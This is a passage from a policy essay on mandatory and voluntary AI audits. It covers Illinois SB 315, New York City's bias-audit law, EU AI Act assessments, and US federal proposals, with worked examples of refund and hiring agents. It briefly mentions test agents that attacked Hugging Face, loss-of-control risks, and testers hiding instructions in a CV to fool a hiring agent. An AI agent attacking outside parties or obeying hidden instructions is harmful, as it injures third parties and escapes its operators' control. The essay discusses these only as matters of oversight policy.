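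The six companies could answer much of the criticism without waiting for the government. When they announce their auditors, they could publish each auditor's qualifications, fee, scope, other work for the company and right to report bad results. Smaller developers would have more trouble following their example because, as Desai points out, they may not be able to afford an audit designed for the largest companies.

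## What laws require and what a certificate leaves uncovered

Customers, insurers and marketplaces can make an audit worthwhile for the refund agent's vendor, but the vendor can still decline. A few laws make audits mandatory for some companies. Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire auditors, and New York City already requires audits of hiring tools. The EU AI Act requires an assessment of every AI system it classes as high-risk, but usually lets the company selling the system do it.

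| | Illinois, SB 315 | New York City, Local Law 144 | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million | Employers and employment agencies | Mainly the vendor, which the Act calls the "provider" |
| What somebody checks | Whether the developer followed the law and its own safety plan | Whether the tool selects people of different sexes and races at different rates | Whether the system meets rules on risk, data, human oversight, accuracy and security |
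| Who checks | An outside auditor | An outside auditor | Usually the provider |
| What becomes public | A summary and a redacted report | A summary of the results | An entry in an EU database |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1,500 per violation per day | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company |
| When the duty starts | January 2028 | July 2023 | December 2027 or August 2028 |

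### Illinois's annual audits of large developers

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, after it passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). California and New York had already imposed transparency and safety duties on large developers, but Illinois was the first state to require an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification. Developers generally assess and describe their own risk management under the earlier laws, but in Illinois an outside auditor will check those descriptions.

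As enacted, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets two thresholds. The developer must have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning, and must have had revenue, together with its affiliates, above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

From 1 January 2028, each such developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as foreseeable and material risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human supervision, carrying out a cyberattack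 or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides whether a model could be dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of using models internally. But the developer chooses its own thresholds and tests. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law's rules on frameworks, new-model reports, and public statements about risk. The audit doesn't have to cover the separate rules on reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

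The developer writes the framework it is audited against, as management writes much of what the auditor checks in a SOC 2 examination. If the developer commits to testing every model for biological risks before staff use it widely, the auditor can compare the test dates with the dates of first use. If the developer promises tests "where appropriate", the auditor has much less to check. Developers have reason to prefer the vaguer wording, because the state can fine them for breaking their own frameworks.

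The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the law doesn't specify any. The auditor must also show competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could meet this requirement with specialist contractors. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the results. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the polluting plants did under Gujarat's usual system. The law creates no register of auditors or routine inspection of their work.

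The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it published under the law. It can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. These limits protect secrets, but they could leave the auditor with few records, making the audit hard to review later.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied. It must describe any material deviations, give the reasons for them, and make recommendations. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, explain the audit method and the kinds of information reviewed, list the people who conducted the audit, and disclose any conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages them. The lead auditor signs the report. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is deployed,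 plus five years.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify what it removes, as far as the reason for secrecy permits. Officials who ask for the report also receive it with redactions, so they may be unable to tell whether the developer labeled an embarrassing finding a trade secret to hide it. The law doesn't give auditors the right to disclose whether a redaction mattered to their conclusions, a right METR has at Anthropic.

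Only the Attorney General can sue over a violation, so a customer or victim can't use this law to claim damages. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, a limited audit (AAL-1) costs less than $1 million and a moderate one (AAL-2) costs at least that much. The law doesn't specify how thorough the audit must be. A developer that cares only about money therefore has a reason to buy an audit, but little reason to buy a thorough one.

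A developer may follow federal rules instead if the state agency designates them as equivalent. Those rules must require independent audits on terms at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's. The White House accord is unlikely to qualify in its present form, because it is voluntary and sets no comparable audit terms.

### New York City's bias audits

New York's Local Law 144 has been in force since July 2023, so researchers can compare its text with what employers have done. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, calls New York the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. An employer that uses a covered tool for hiring or promotion must have it independently audited every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, but the employer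 can refuse unless another law requires one, for example because of a disability.

The auditor mainly calculates impact ratios. For each group,

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and a screening agent passes 300 men and 210 women to a recruiter. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.70. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Hispanic women. The law doesn't require ratios for age or disability.

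Small groups make the impact ratio unreliable. If 20 men and 20 women apply and the agent passes six men and four women, the ratio for women is 0.67, but one more successful woman would raise it to 0.83. City rules therefore let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. In the published audits, employers omitted 20% of the impact ratios for this reason, and most of those would have been for indigenous groups.

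Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. In US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 commonly prompts a closer look for discrimination, under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. An employer with a ratio of 0.70 can satisfy Local Law 144 by publishing it and can keep using the tool, but the figure could help someone suing the employer under federal discrimination law.

For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking the students' findings and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14, or 5%, had posted an audit. Most employers in the sample hire Cornell graduates, so the rates may differ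 for warehouses or restaurants.

These figures don't prove that 95% of the employers broke the law. Some may not use a hiring tool, and others may have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs. Some may not know about the law or may be waiting for an auditor. Others may have kept their audits private, emailed their notices to candidates, or posted the documents where the students didn't find them. The study's title refers to the fact that outsiders can count the employers that visibly comply but can't tell which of the others are breaking the law.

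The law's narrow scope probably explains much of the low count. It covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, an employer that gives an agent's score 50% of the weight, an interview 30% and references 20% needs an audit, but one that gives the same agent's score and the interview 40% each may not. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* confirms that employers can stay outside the law by giving human managers the predominant role.

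Employers use this discretion. Of the 26 that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company used such tools elsewhere but avoided them for New York jobs, which may be sensible but leaves the tools unaudited.

Employers may also withhold bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the audit. *Null Compliance* found one employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two areas. That employer may have stopped using the tool in New York, and it did not answer the researchers' questions. Even so, the interviews make selective publication a likely explanation for how few of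 the published ratios are below 0.8.

The city has done little to find such cases. The New York State Comptroller reviewed its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The auditors also called the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible. That is a serious weakness because enforcement depends on complaints, and an applicant who has never seen a notice has little reason to complain.

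At $1,500 a day, one violation that lasts a year costs $547,500, although the law doesn't specify whether a violation means a tool, a job posting or an applicant. If the city catches one violation in 17, the expected fine is only about $32,000. If publishing a ratio of 0.70 adds a 5% chance of a $1 million discrimination claim, it costs the employer $50,000 on average. The 5% is invented, but the comparison shows why a duty to publish can fail when withholding the audit is cheaper.

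The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt advise employers to prepare for stronger enforcement. More inspections would help find withheld audits, but would do less about employers that have put their tools outside the law by changing how much weight they give the score.

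### When a company may assess itself in the EU

The EU AI Act treats two kinds of AI system as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as biometric identification, education, recruitment and credit scoring. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as medical devices and lifts, and an AI system can be high-risk because it is part of such a product. Providers of both kinds must complete a conformity assessment before selling the system.

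The amended rules in Future of Life Institute's *Article 43* determine whether the provider needs a "notified body", an outside organisation that a national authority has designated for this work. The dates come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026.

| Kind of high-risk system | Example | Who does the assessment | When the duties apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems in Annex III | Software that identifies people by their faces | The provider or a notified body if the provider fully applies the official standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
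| All other uses in Annex III | An agent that screens job applicants | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the laws in Annex I, Section A | A medical device that uses AI | Whoever the product's own law requires, which may be a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

A self-assessment is a first-party check. The provider compares its quality-management system and technical documents with the Act's requirements, and checks that its design process and its monitoring after sale match those documents. It then signs a declaration of conformity and registers the system in an EU database. Authorities can later demand the documents and impose fines, so a false declaration is risky, but no independent party has to test the hiring agent before employers start using it.

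A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission requested to support a particular law. Once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence that it doesn't. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the standards should help companies turn the legal requirements into concrete processes. When standards are missing, the Commission can adopt "common specifications" that have a similar effect.

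Standards also affect who checks biometric systems. A provider that fully applies the standards may assess itself, but it must use a notified body if no standards or common specifications exist. A late standard therefore means more outside checks of these systems. The hiring agent's provider assesses itself either way, but without a standard it has to work out for itself things such as what level of accuracy is appropriate.

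The EU's legislators postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026, citing delays in standards and in setting up national authorities. A provider that lawfully sells at least one unit of a high-risk system before the new deadline may keep selling the same type and model afterwards without any assessment, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A vendor that puts its hiring agent on the EU market in November 2027 could therefore sell an unchanged version for years.

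Few agents stay unchanged that long. Replacing the underlying model could well count as a significant change in design, which would bring the agent under the full rules. The exemption gives vendors a reason to keep an old model, even if a newer one is less biased.

A "substantial modification" after the first assessment requires a new one. VDE, a German testing and certification organisation, notes an exception for changes that the provider determined and documented in advance. A vendor might try to use this exception by listing future model updates in its first assessment, along with the tests each new model must pass. However, the Act describes the exception in terms of systems that continue to learn after sale, so it may not cover replacing the whole model.

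The refund agent's vendor can't show an auditor how its model's developer works. The amended Act could help providers of high-risk systems with this problem. It requires the provider and the company that supplies its model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The vendor of a hiring agent could use this rule to ask for results on bias or notice of updates. The rule doesn't cover the refund agent, because it isn't high-risk.

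### Outside evaluators in the EU's code of practice

Developers of general-purpose models, such as GPT or Claude, have separate duties under the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act says pose "systemic risk", must evaluate them and reduce the risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how they can do this.

Developers that sign the code's chapter on safety and security commit to having qualified, independent external evaluators test such models, in addition to their own tests. A developer can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. The second is when the developer looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and couldn't appoint one. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when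 deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exception is reasonable while few organisations can do this work, but it makes the commitment depend on the supply of evaluators and the terms the developer offers. A good evaluator might turn down a contract that allows three weeks and no access to the model's reasoning. The code also has limited legal force. Under the 2026 amendments, codes of practice don't give a presumption of conformity, although developers can show how they comply by relying on a code that the authorities have assessed as adequate. A developer that doesn't sign can show compliance in another way.

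The evaluations concern large-scale risks such as help with biological weapons and loss of control. As with METR's reviews, an employer can't infer from a favourable result that a hiring agent built on the model treats men and women alike.

### A hiring agent with three certificates

Suppose a retailer with shops in New York and Dublin buys an agent to screen job applicants. The agent scores each CV and passes the best to a recruiter, who never sees the rest. The vendor has a SOC 2 Type 2 report that covers security, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and an AIUC-1 certificate.

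The retailer relies solely on the agent's score to screen people out, so Local Law 144 applies to it in New York. The EU Act will apply to both companies from December 2027. The vendor will have to assess the agent, and the retailer will have to tell applicants that the agent is in use and have competent people oversee it. The table compares these duties with the vendor's three documents.

| Legal duty | SOC 2 report | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | AIUC-1 certificate |
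|---|---|---|---|
| New York: have an independent bias audit every year | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| New York: publish the results and notify candidates | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| EU: manage risks to health, safety and rights | Helps with security risks | Helps, because the vendor has assessed the agent's effects on people | Helps with the risks that the vendor listed |
| EU: examine training and test data for bias | Misses | Helps if the vendor's own procedures cover it | Misses |
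| EU: keep logs | Helps if the auditor tested the logging controls | Helps with the procedures | Helps, because the vendor must keep records of tool calls |
| EU: let people oversee and stop the agent | Misses | Helps with assigning responsibility | Helps only if the vendor chose the optional controls |
| EU: make the agent accurate, robust and secure | Helps with security | Helps with planning the tests | Helps with resistance to attack |
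| EU: run a quality-management system | Helps with managing changes | Helps most | Helps only if the vendor chose the optional requirement |
| EU: assess conformity, sign the declaration and register | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| EU: tell applicants about the agent | Misses | Misses | Misses |

None of the documents fully satisfies any of these duties, because they serve other purposes. A SOC 2 auditor could find that engineers had approval for every change, and AIUC's testers could fail to fool the agent with instructions hidden in a CV. The agent could still pass 30% of the men and 21% of the women to the recruiter, and neither the auditor nor the testers would have calculated the ratio between those rates.

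The retailer therefore needs a separate bias audit, and DLA Piper advises employers not to assume that a vendor's audit complies with the law. City rules let an employer rely on an audit that pools data from several employers using the same tool, if the employer contributes its own data. The 18 audits in *Null Compliance* included only 13 different reports because some employers had posted the same one. Pooled data can hide a problem at one employer. An agent with an impact ratio of 0.90 across 50 employers could still have a ratio of 0.70 at the retailer, which might set different job requirements.

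A firm that already works for the vendor may not be independent enough to do the bias audit. Local Law 144 requires an auditor with no financial stake in the company or the outcome. If AIUC insured the agent, it would be an awkward choice of auditor because it would lose money on any discrimination claim the policy covered.

ISO/IEC 42001 comes closest to the EU requirements. But ISO and IEC wrote it as an international standard, not at the Commission's request to support the AI Act, so the certificate doesn't by itself give a presumption of conformity. It also covers only how the vendor manages its AI systems, while the Act requires the hiring agent itself to meet rules on accuracy, data and oversight. The vendor can reuse its risk assessments and procedures, but it still has to compare the agent with each requirement and fill the gaps.

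The vendor could use the results of AIUC-1's quarterly tests as evidence of robustness, but not as evidence that the agent picks suitable candidates, unless the testers measured that too. A hiring agent can resist every attack and still reject good applicants over a two-year gap in their CVs.

The European rules also require less independence than the vendor's voluntary certificates. By the end of 2027, three outside firms may have examined parts of the agent at the vendor's request, while the vendor alone carried out the assessment the law requires. An employer that wants to know whether the agent meets the Act's requirements should ask for the vendor's technical documents and declaration, and find out which claims in them an outsider has tested.

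### Why most deployed agents face no audit duty

None of the three audit and assessment duties applies to the refund agent. Its vendor doesn't train a frontier model, and the agent could hardly cause a catastrophe as Illinois defines it. Reaching the $1 billion threshold would take 25 million wrong refunds of $40 each in a single incident. New York's law covers only hiring and promotion, and refunds are not on the EU's list of sensitive uses. California's two new laws don't require an audit either, because SB 813 leaves audits voluntary and AB 1405 regulates the people who perform them.

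The refund agent's vendor does have a smaller duty in the EU. Since August 2026, it has had to design the agent so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. A shopper would then know that software wrote the refusal email, but not whether the software followed the returns policy.

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, exposes some deployed agents to an independent audit. It requires yearly outside audits of very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under the 2026 amendments, regulators examining an AI system built into such a platform will start with the platform's existing risk assessments and audits. An agent that handles refunds for a marketplace of that size could therefore come up in an audit, while the same agent answering a small shop's email would not. Even then, the auditor examines the platform's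 broad duties to its users and may never test individual refunds.

Legislators have reserved audits for cases where they expect the worst harm or danger to people's rights. This is a defensible use of a small number of auditors, since a shop whose agent only answers questions about opening hours would gain little from a compulsory $60,000 audit. In other cases, legislators rely mostly on laws that make businesses pay when something goes wrong, such as the consumer law that makes a shop responsible for its agent. These laws do little for a shopper who is wrongly refused $60 and accepts the decision, or for 10,000 such shoppers who don't know about each other.

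Laws that depend on an agent's use also have a practical weakness, because that use can change faster than a conventional program's. Suppose job applications start arriving in the inbox that the refund agent reads, and the shop's manager instructs it to sort them and reply to the unsuitable candidates. The agent is now screening applicants, though nobody has changed its model or code. If the shop is in the EU and the high-risk rules apply, the shop may have become the provider of a high-risk system, with a duty to assess it. The original vendor would normally have to help with documents and technical access, but not if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its agent into a high-risk system. A careful vendor will include that restriction in its terms.

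## Proposals to make independent evaluation mandatory

The main American proposals for mandatory evaluation wouldn't cover the refund agent either, because they apply to companies that train the most capable models. They differ mostly in what happens when an evaluator finds a problem. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (House of Representatives, 2026). On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a stricter plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Brundage and colleagues propose a more gradual approach, in which every leading developer would have at least a limited audit (AAL-1) and the most advanced would soon move to a moderate one (AAL-2).

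| | House draft | Amodei's plan | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and revenue above $500 million | Training a new frontier model, or using one internally | No legal duty at first; stronger incentives bring developers in |
| Who evaluates | A licensed private auditor, twice a year | Government agencies or licensed outsiders, and evaluators embedded in the company | Private auditors with access to non-public information |
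| What follows from a bad finding | The auditor reports it to a federal agency and recommends repairs | The government can block the release, the training or the internal use | Customers, insurers and regulators decide how to respond |
| Whether it covers deployed agents | No | Only through the models they run on | No |

The gradual approach gives auditors time to improve their methods and train staff, but developers can refuse audits until the incentives are strong enough.

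### What the House draft would require

The House draft has the same size thresholds as Illinois's law but asks more of the auditor. The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer followed the law and its own safety plan. An auditor under the House draft would also judge whether the plan is good enough, meaning that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A simple way to write this test is

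*B* > *pD*,

where *B* is the expected benefit, *p* the chance of a catastrophe after all precautions, and *D* the damage it would do.

Suppose a model brings $20 billion a year in benefits and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The model passes if *p* is below 2% a year. An auditor who puts the chance at 1% would approve the developer's precautions, and one who puts it at 3% would reject them. Nobody can measure such a probability well enough to prove either auditor wrong. The test also allows more risk as the benefits grow, so a very profitable model could pass with a chance of disaster that most people would find alarming.

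The draft is stronger on access. The developer would have to give the auditor unredacted records and access to systems and staff, and the auditor's report would have to describe any important limits. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, would license the auditors. It could order extra audits to reproduce earlier findings, like the rechecks in Gujarat. An auditor would have seven days to tell the Center after learning that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, perhaps because a model has gained new abilities.

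A developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing an audit, withholding access or misreporting the results. Over a year, the fines could reach $365 million, far more than Illinois can impose. The fines don't apply to poor audit results. Regulations could require some repairs, and the Attorney General could go to court to enforce the law, but the audit provisions don't give the Center the power to block a release.

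Buyers would learn little from these audits. The reports go to the Center and are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the Center publishes only combined findings. The refund agent's vendor couldn't tell from those findings which developer had done worst.

The draft also protects auditors from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they audited. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries caused by an auditor's wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. This protection might persuade more firms to accept audit work, but careless auditors would have less to lose. The Center would have to make up for that by revoking licences, which the draft requires if models that an auditor verified turn out to lack acceptable precautions.

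The bipartisan draft would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, so Illinois's audit requirement would probably lapse. States could still regulate deployed systems, which means New York City's bias audits could continue and a state could pass its own law on refund agents. The federal audit requirement would also end after three years unless Congress renewed it. Because developers would have a year to hire their first auditor, each would undergo only about four or five audits before the requirement expired. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

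### The blocked Senate bill

Senators have also tried to make safety reviews mandatory. On 29 September, the day of the White House accord, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. Senator Ted Cruz objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026). A single objection blocks a bill under this procedure, so the result doesn't show how many senators opposed it.

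*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that day that separate talks between the parties were also stalling. The negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In October, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed a framework with mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing, according to *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (Stiffler, 2026).

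Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). A federal mandate would then need enough Republican votes to override the veto.

### Amodei's plan

In June, Amodei suggested treating advanced models like aircraft, with compulsory testing and government power to block or reverse a release. His November plan also covers models that a company uses only internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were taking an internal test.

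Stanton sets out the plan's five parts. A company would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could stop the training, internal use or release under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Embedded evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees.

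The last two parts of the plan would limit the speed of AI development. One would keep a much stronger model from helping to build its successors for a period that *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) gives as 60 to 90 days. The other would slow the growth of AI capabilities across the industry. Amodei calls the plan an early outline, and it does not yet settle how much risk is unacceptable, which is its hardest question. A government that can block a model needs a clearer answer to that question than an auditor who only recommends repairs.

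### The case for a mandate

The people an AI system harms are often not the ones who buy it. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in how OpenAI isolated its test agents. Similarly, if the refund agent handles 1 million valid claims a year across all its shops and wrongly refuses 2% of them, worth $60 each, shoppers lose $1.2 million. A $60,000 audit that led the vendor to halve the error rate would save shoppers $600,000, but the shops would have to pay it, so neither they nor the vendor has much reason to order the audit.

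An opponent of a mandate could answer that a consumer regulator should test refund agents itself. It could pose as a shopper, send 1,000 valid claims and fine the shops whose agents refused too many. This would cost honest vendors nothing. Such testing works less well for failures that a shopper can't trigger safely, such as a leak of other customers' addresses, and not at all for a model that nobody outside the company can use.

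A mandate would also reach companies that avoid voluntary audits. Careless companies may seek out lenient certificates, as they did with the privacy seals, but they have a reason to avoid strict ones. Stanton quotes Amodei's argument that one company's defection could endanger the public even if all the others were careful. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and organisations including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen argued that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow and that audits must be mandatory and independent.

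Anthropic waits 14 days before letting a new model do research on improving later ones, compared with the 60 to 90 days in Amodei's plan. The shorter wait shows the limits of acting alone, since a company that waited three months while its competitors didn't could lose much of its lead.

But a legal duty doesn't change what careless companies do unless somebody enforces it. In New York City, researchers found posted bias audits for only 5% of employers with open jobs. If careful companies pay for audits and careless ones ignore the law, the careless ones have lower costs. This objection is weaker for frontier developers, because there are so few that a regulator can easily find them all. Enforcement would be a serious problem for a law that covered thousands of agent vendors and the companies that reconfigure their products.

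Common rules would also let buyers compare results. One vendor might report that its agent wrongly pays 0.5% of expired claims, while another reports 2%. The second agent could still be better if its auditor tested it with hostile emails and the first auditor used polite ones. A law could require both auditors to report the same measures from tests of similar difficulty.

If all audits use standard tests, one badly chosen criterion would weaken every audit. A regulator could reduce this risk by standardizing only what auditors report and by replacing the test cases regularly.

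### The case against

Many opponents of a mandate argue that the tests aren't ready. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a related criticism of OpenAI's proposed framework, arguing that it is much more specific about overriding state laws than about measurement methods, risk thresholds or the institutions that would assess developers. Policymakers would have to build most of what the framework needs to work. The House draft has a similar gap, since it has each auditor propose its own benchmarks and methods.

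Legislators could require only what auditors can already do. An auditor can confirm that code enforces a $500 limit, check whether logs are complete, and count wrong payments in a stated number of tests. The law could require these results without setting a pass mark, and add one once testers agree on how to measure the risk. This is better than setting a pass mark that nobody can defend, though it wouldn't satisfy someone worried about a catastrophe next year.

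David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the largest companies would use regulation to keep out competitors. VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying that the plan's requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially when they sell a single family of models. He argues that it doesn't work for the many small custom models that businesses are starting to use.

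Sacks's argument is much stronger against compulsory audits of every agent than against audits of the largest developers. Two moderate audits a year at $1 million each would cost 0.4% of revenue for a developer at the House draft's $500 million threshold, and 0.004% for one with revenue of $50 billion. The burden is light even for the smaller developer. But a single $60,000 audit would cost an agent vendor with sales of $2 million 3% of its revenue.

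Amodei's plan would also impose costs beyond the auditor's fees. A large developer can sell its existing models during a 90-day wait, but a challenger whose only model is unfinished might run out of money.

The simplest reply to Sacks is that Amodei's plan concerns frontier models, not small custom ones. A law would need careful wording to preserve that limit. The House draft counts both a model's original training and later fine-tuning towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but doesn't make clear whether a large bank that fine-tunes a downloaded frontier model has "trained" one. If so, the bank could need two audits a year.

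VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates worry about small models, especially those that anyone can download and strip of safeguards. The concern is fair, but it makes Sacks's objection harder to answer, because a law that exempts small models would miss some dangerous ones, while covering them would make small companies pay.

Some critics on the left who want regulation also worry about regulatory capture. Noah (2026) argues in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* that Trump is wrong to reject regulation, but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. One possible remedy, found in ARI's letter, is for the government to write the safety standards. Anthropic already has embedded evaluators, so it would gain from a law that made its competitors accept them. Its proposals should be checked closely for that reason, though they aren't wrong just because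 Anthropic would benefit.

Requiring agents to pass an audit could also make buyers careless. Suppose 10% of refund agents are unsafe, and an unsafe agent costs a shop $50,000 a year, or $25,000 if staff review its payouts each week. Every agent must be audited, and auditors pass 95% of the safe ones. The table shows what happens if shops stop their weekly reviews once an agent has passed.

| Situation | Chance that the shop's agent is unsafe | Shop's expected loss per year |
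|---|---|---|
| No audit, weekly reviews | 10% | $2,500 |
| Passed by a lenient auditor (who passes 80% of unsafe agents), no reviews | 8.6% | $4,300 |
| Passed by a strict auditor (who passes 20% of unsafe agents), no reviews | 2.3% | $1,100 |

The lenient audit removes some bad agents but leaves shops worse off, because they give up a check that worked better. The strict audit helps even though shops become less careful. A regulator could limit the damage by requiring auditors to publish error rates with every pass and making the pass conditional on continued reviews. It would still need a way to find the lenient auditors, and a mandate makes this more urgent because it guarantees them customers.

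### Duties scaled to an agent's permissions

Legislators could require audits for only some agents, depending on what each agent can do without approval.

| What the agent can do alone | Possible duty |
|---|---|
| Draft replies that staff check and send | The vendor declares that it has tested the agent |
| Issue small refunds that staff can reverse | An outside tester publishes results once a year |
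| Issue large refunds, or reject claims | An outside auditor examines the agent every year and after a change of model |

A refund limit alone would be a poor trigger, because a small error can happen thousands of times. A better measure is the most an agent could lose before somebody notices:

*E* = *a* × *n* × *t*,

where *a* is the largest payment it can make alone, *n* the number of payments it can make each day, and *t* the number of days between reviews. An agent that can make 400 refunds a day of up to $500 each, with weekly reviews, could lose $1.4 million. Daily reviews would reduce this to $200,000, and a $50 limit with weekly reviews to $140,000. A shop could therefore avoid the heaviest duty by making its agent safer, which it can't do under a rule based on revenue or computing power.

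This design would cover agents that the frontier proposals leave out, and would exempt most small custom models. It would also cover changes of use, since a shop that raised its limit from $500 to $5,000 would move into a stricter class. The shop would need to be responsible for that move, because the vendor may not know about the change. The vendor could help by building in a maximum that customers can't exceed.

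The formula doesn't count harm that doesn't involve a payment. An agent that can only reject claims has an *E* of zero, yet it could deprive thousands of shoppers of their money. The law would have to count decisions against people separately. It would also have to add up the permissions of connected agents, or a shop could split one agent into ten, each with a tenth of the daily payments.

### Disclosing whether an audit took place

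A lighter law could leave audits voluntary but require vendors to disclose whether they had one. Under a similar duty in the House draft, frontier developers with revenue above $50 million would have to publish the extent to which a third party assessed each new model. The duty to have an audit would start at $500 million.

The refund agent's vendor might have to print "no outside audit" on its product page, or else name the auditor, the version, the scope and the expiry date. This would cost very little. Buyers today can't tell a vendor that never had an audit from one that had an audit but doesn't mention it. If unaudited vendors had to disclose this, careful buyers could avoid them or ask for a lower price, and some of those vendors would decide that an audit is worth the money.

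A vendor that only had to say whether its agent was audited could answer "yes" after a cheap or narrow audit, so vendors should have to disclose the details. They should also have to disclose audits that they commissioned and then abandoned or kept private, which would make bad results harder to hide. A regulator can check these facts without deciding how safe an agent should be. But disclosure does little for shoppers, who don't choose the agent and will probably never see its product page.

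### Legal protection in exchange for an audit

Lawmakers could also reward audited vendors with some protection in lawsuits. California's SB 813 offers weak protection by treating an audit as relevant evidence that doesn't decide the case. A stronger law could presume that an audited vendor had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise, limit the damages, or block the lawsuit. The House draft protects auditors but not the developers they audit.

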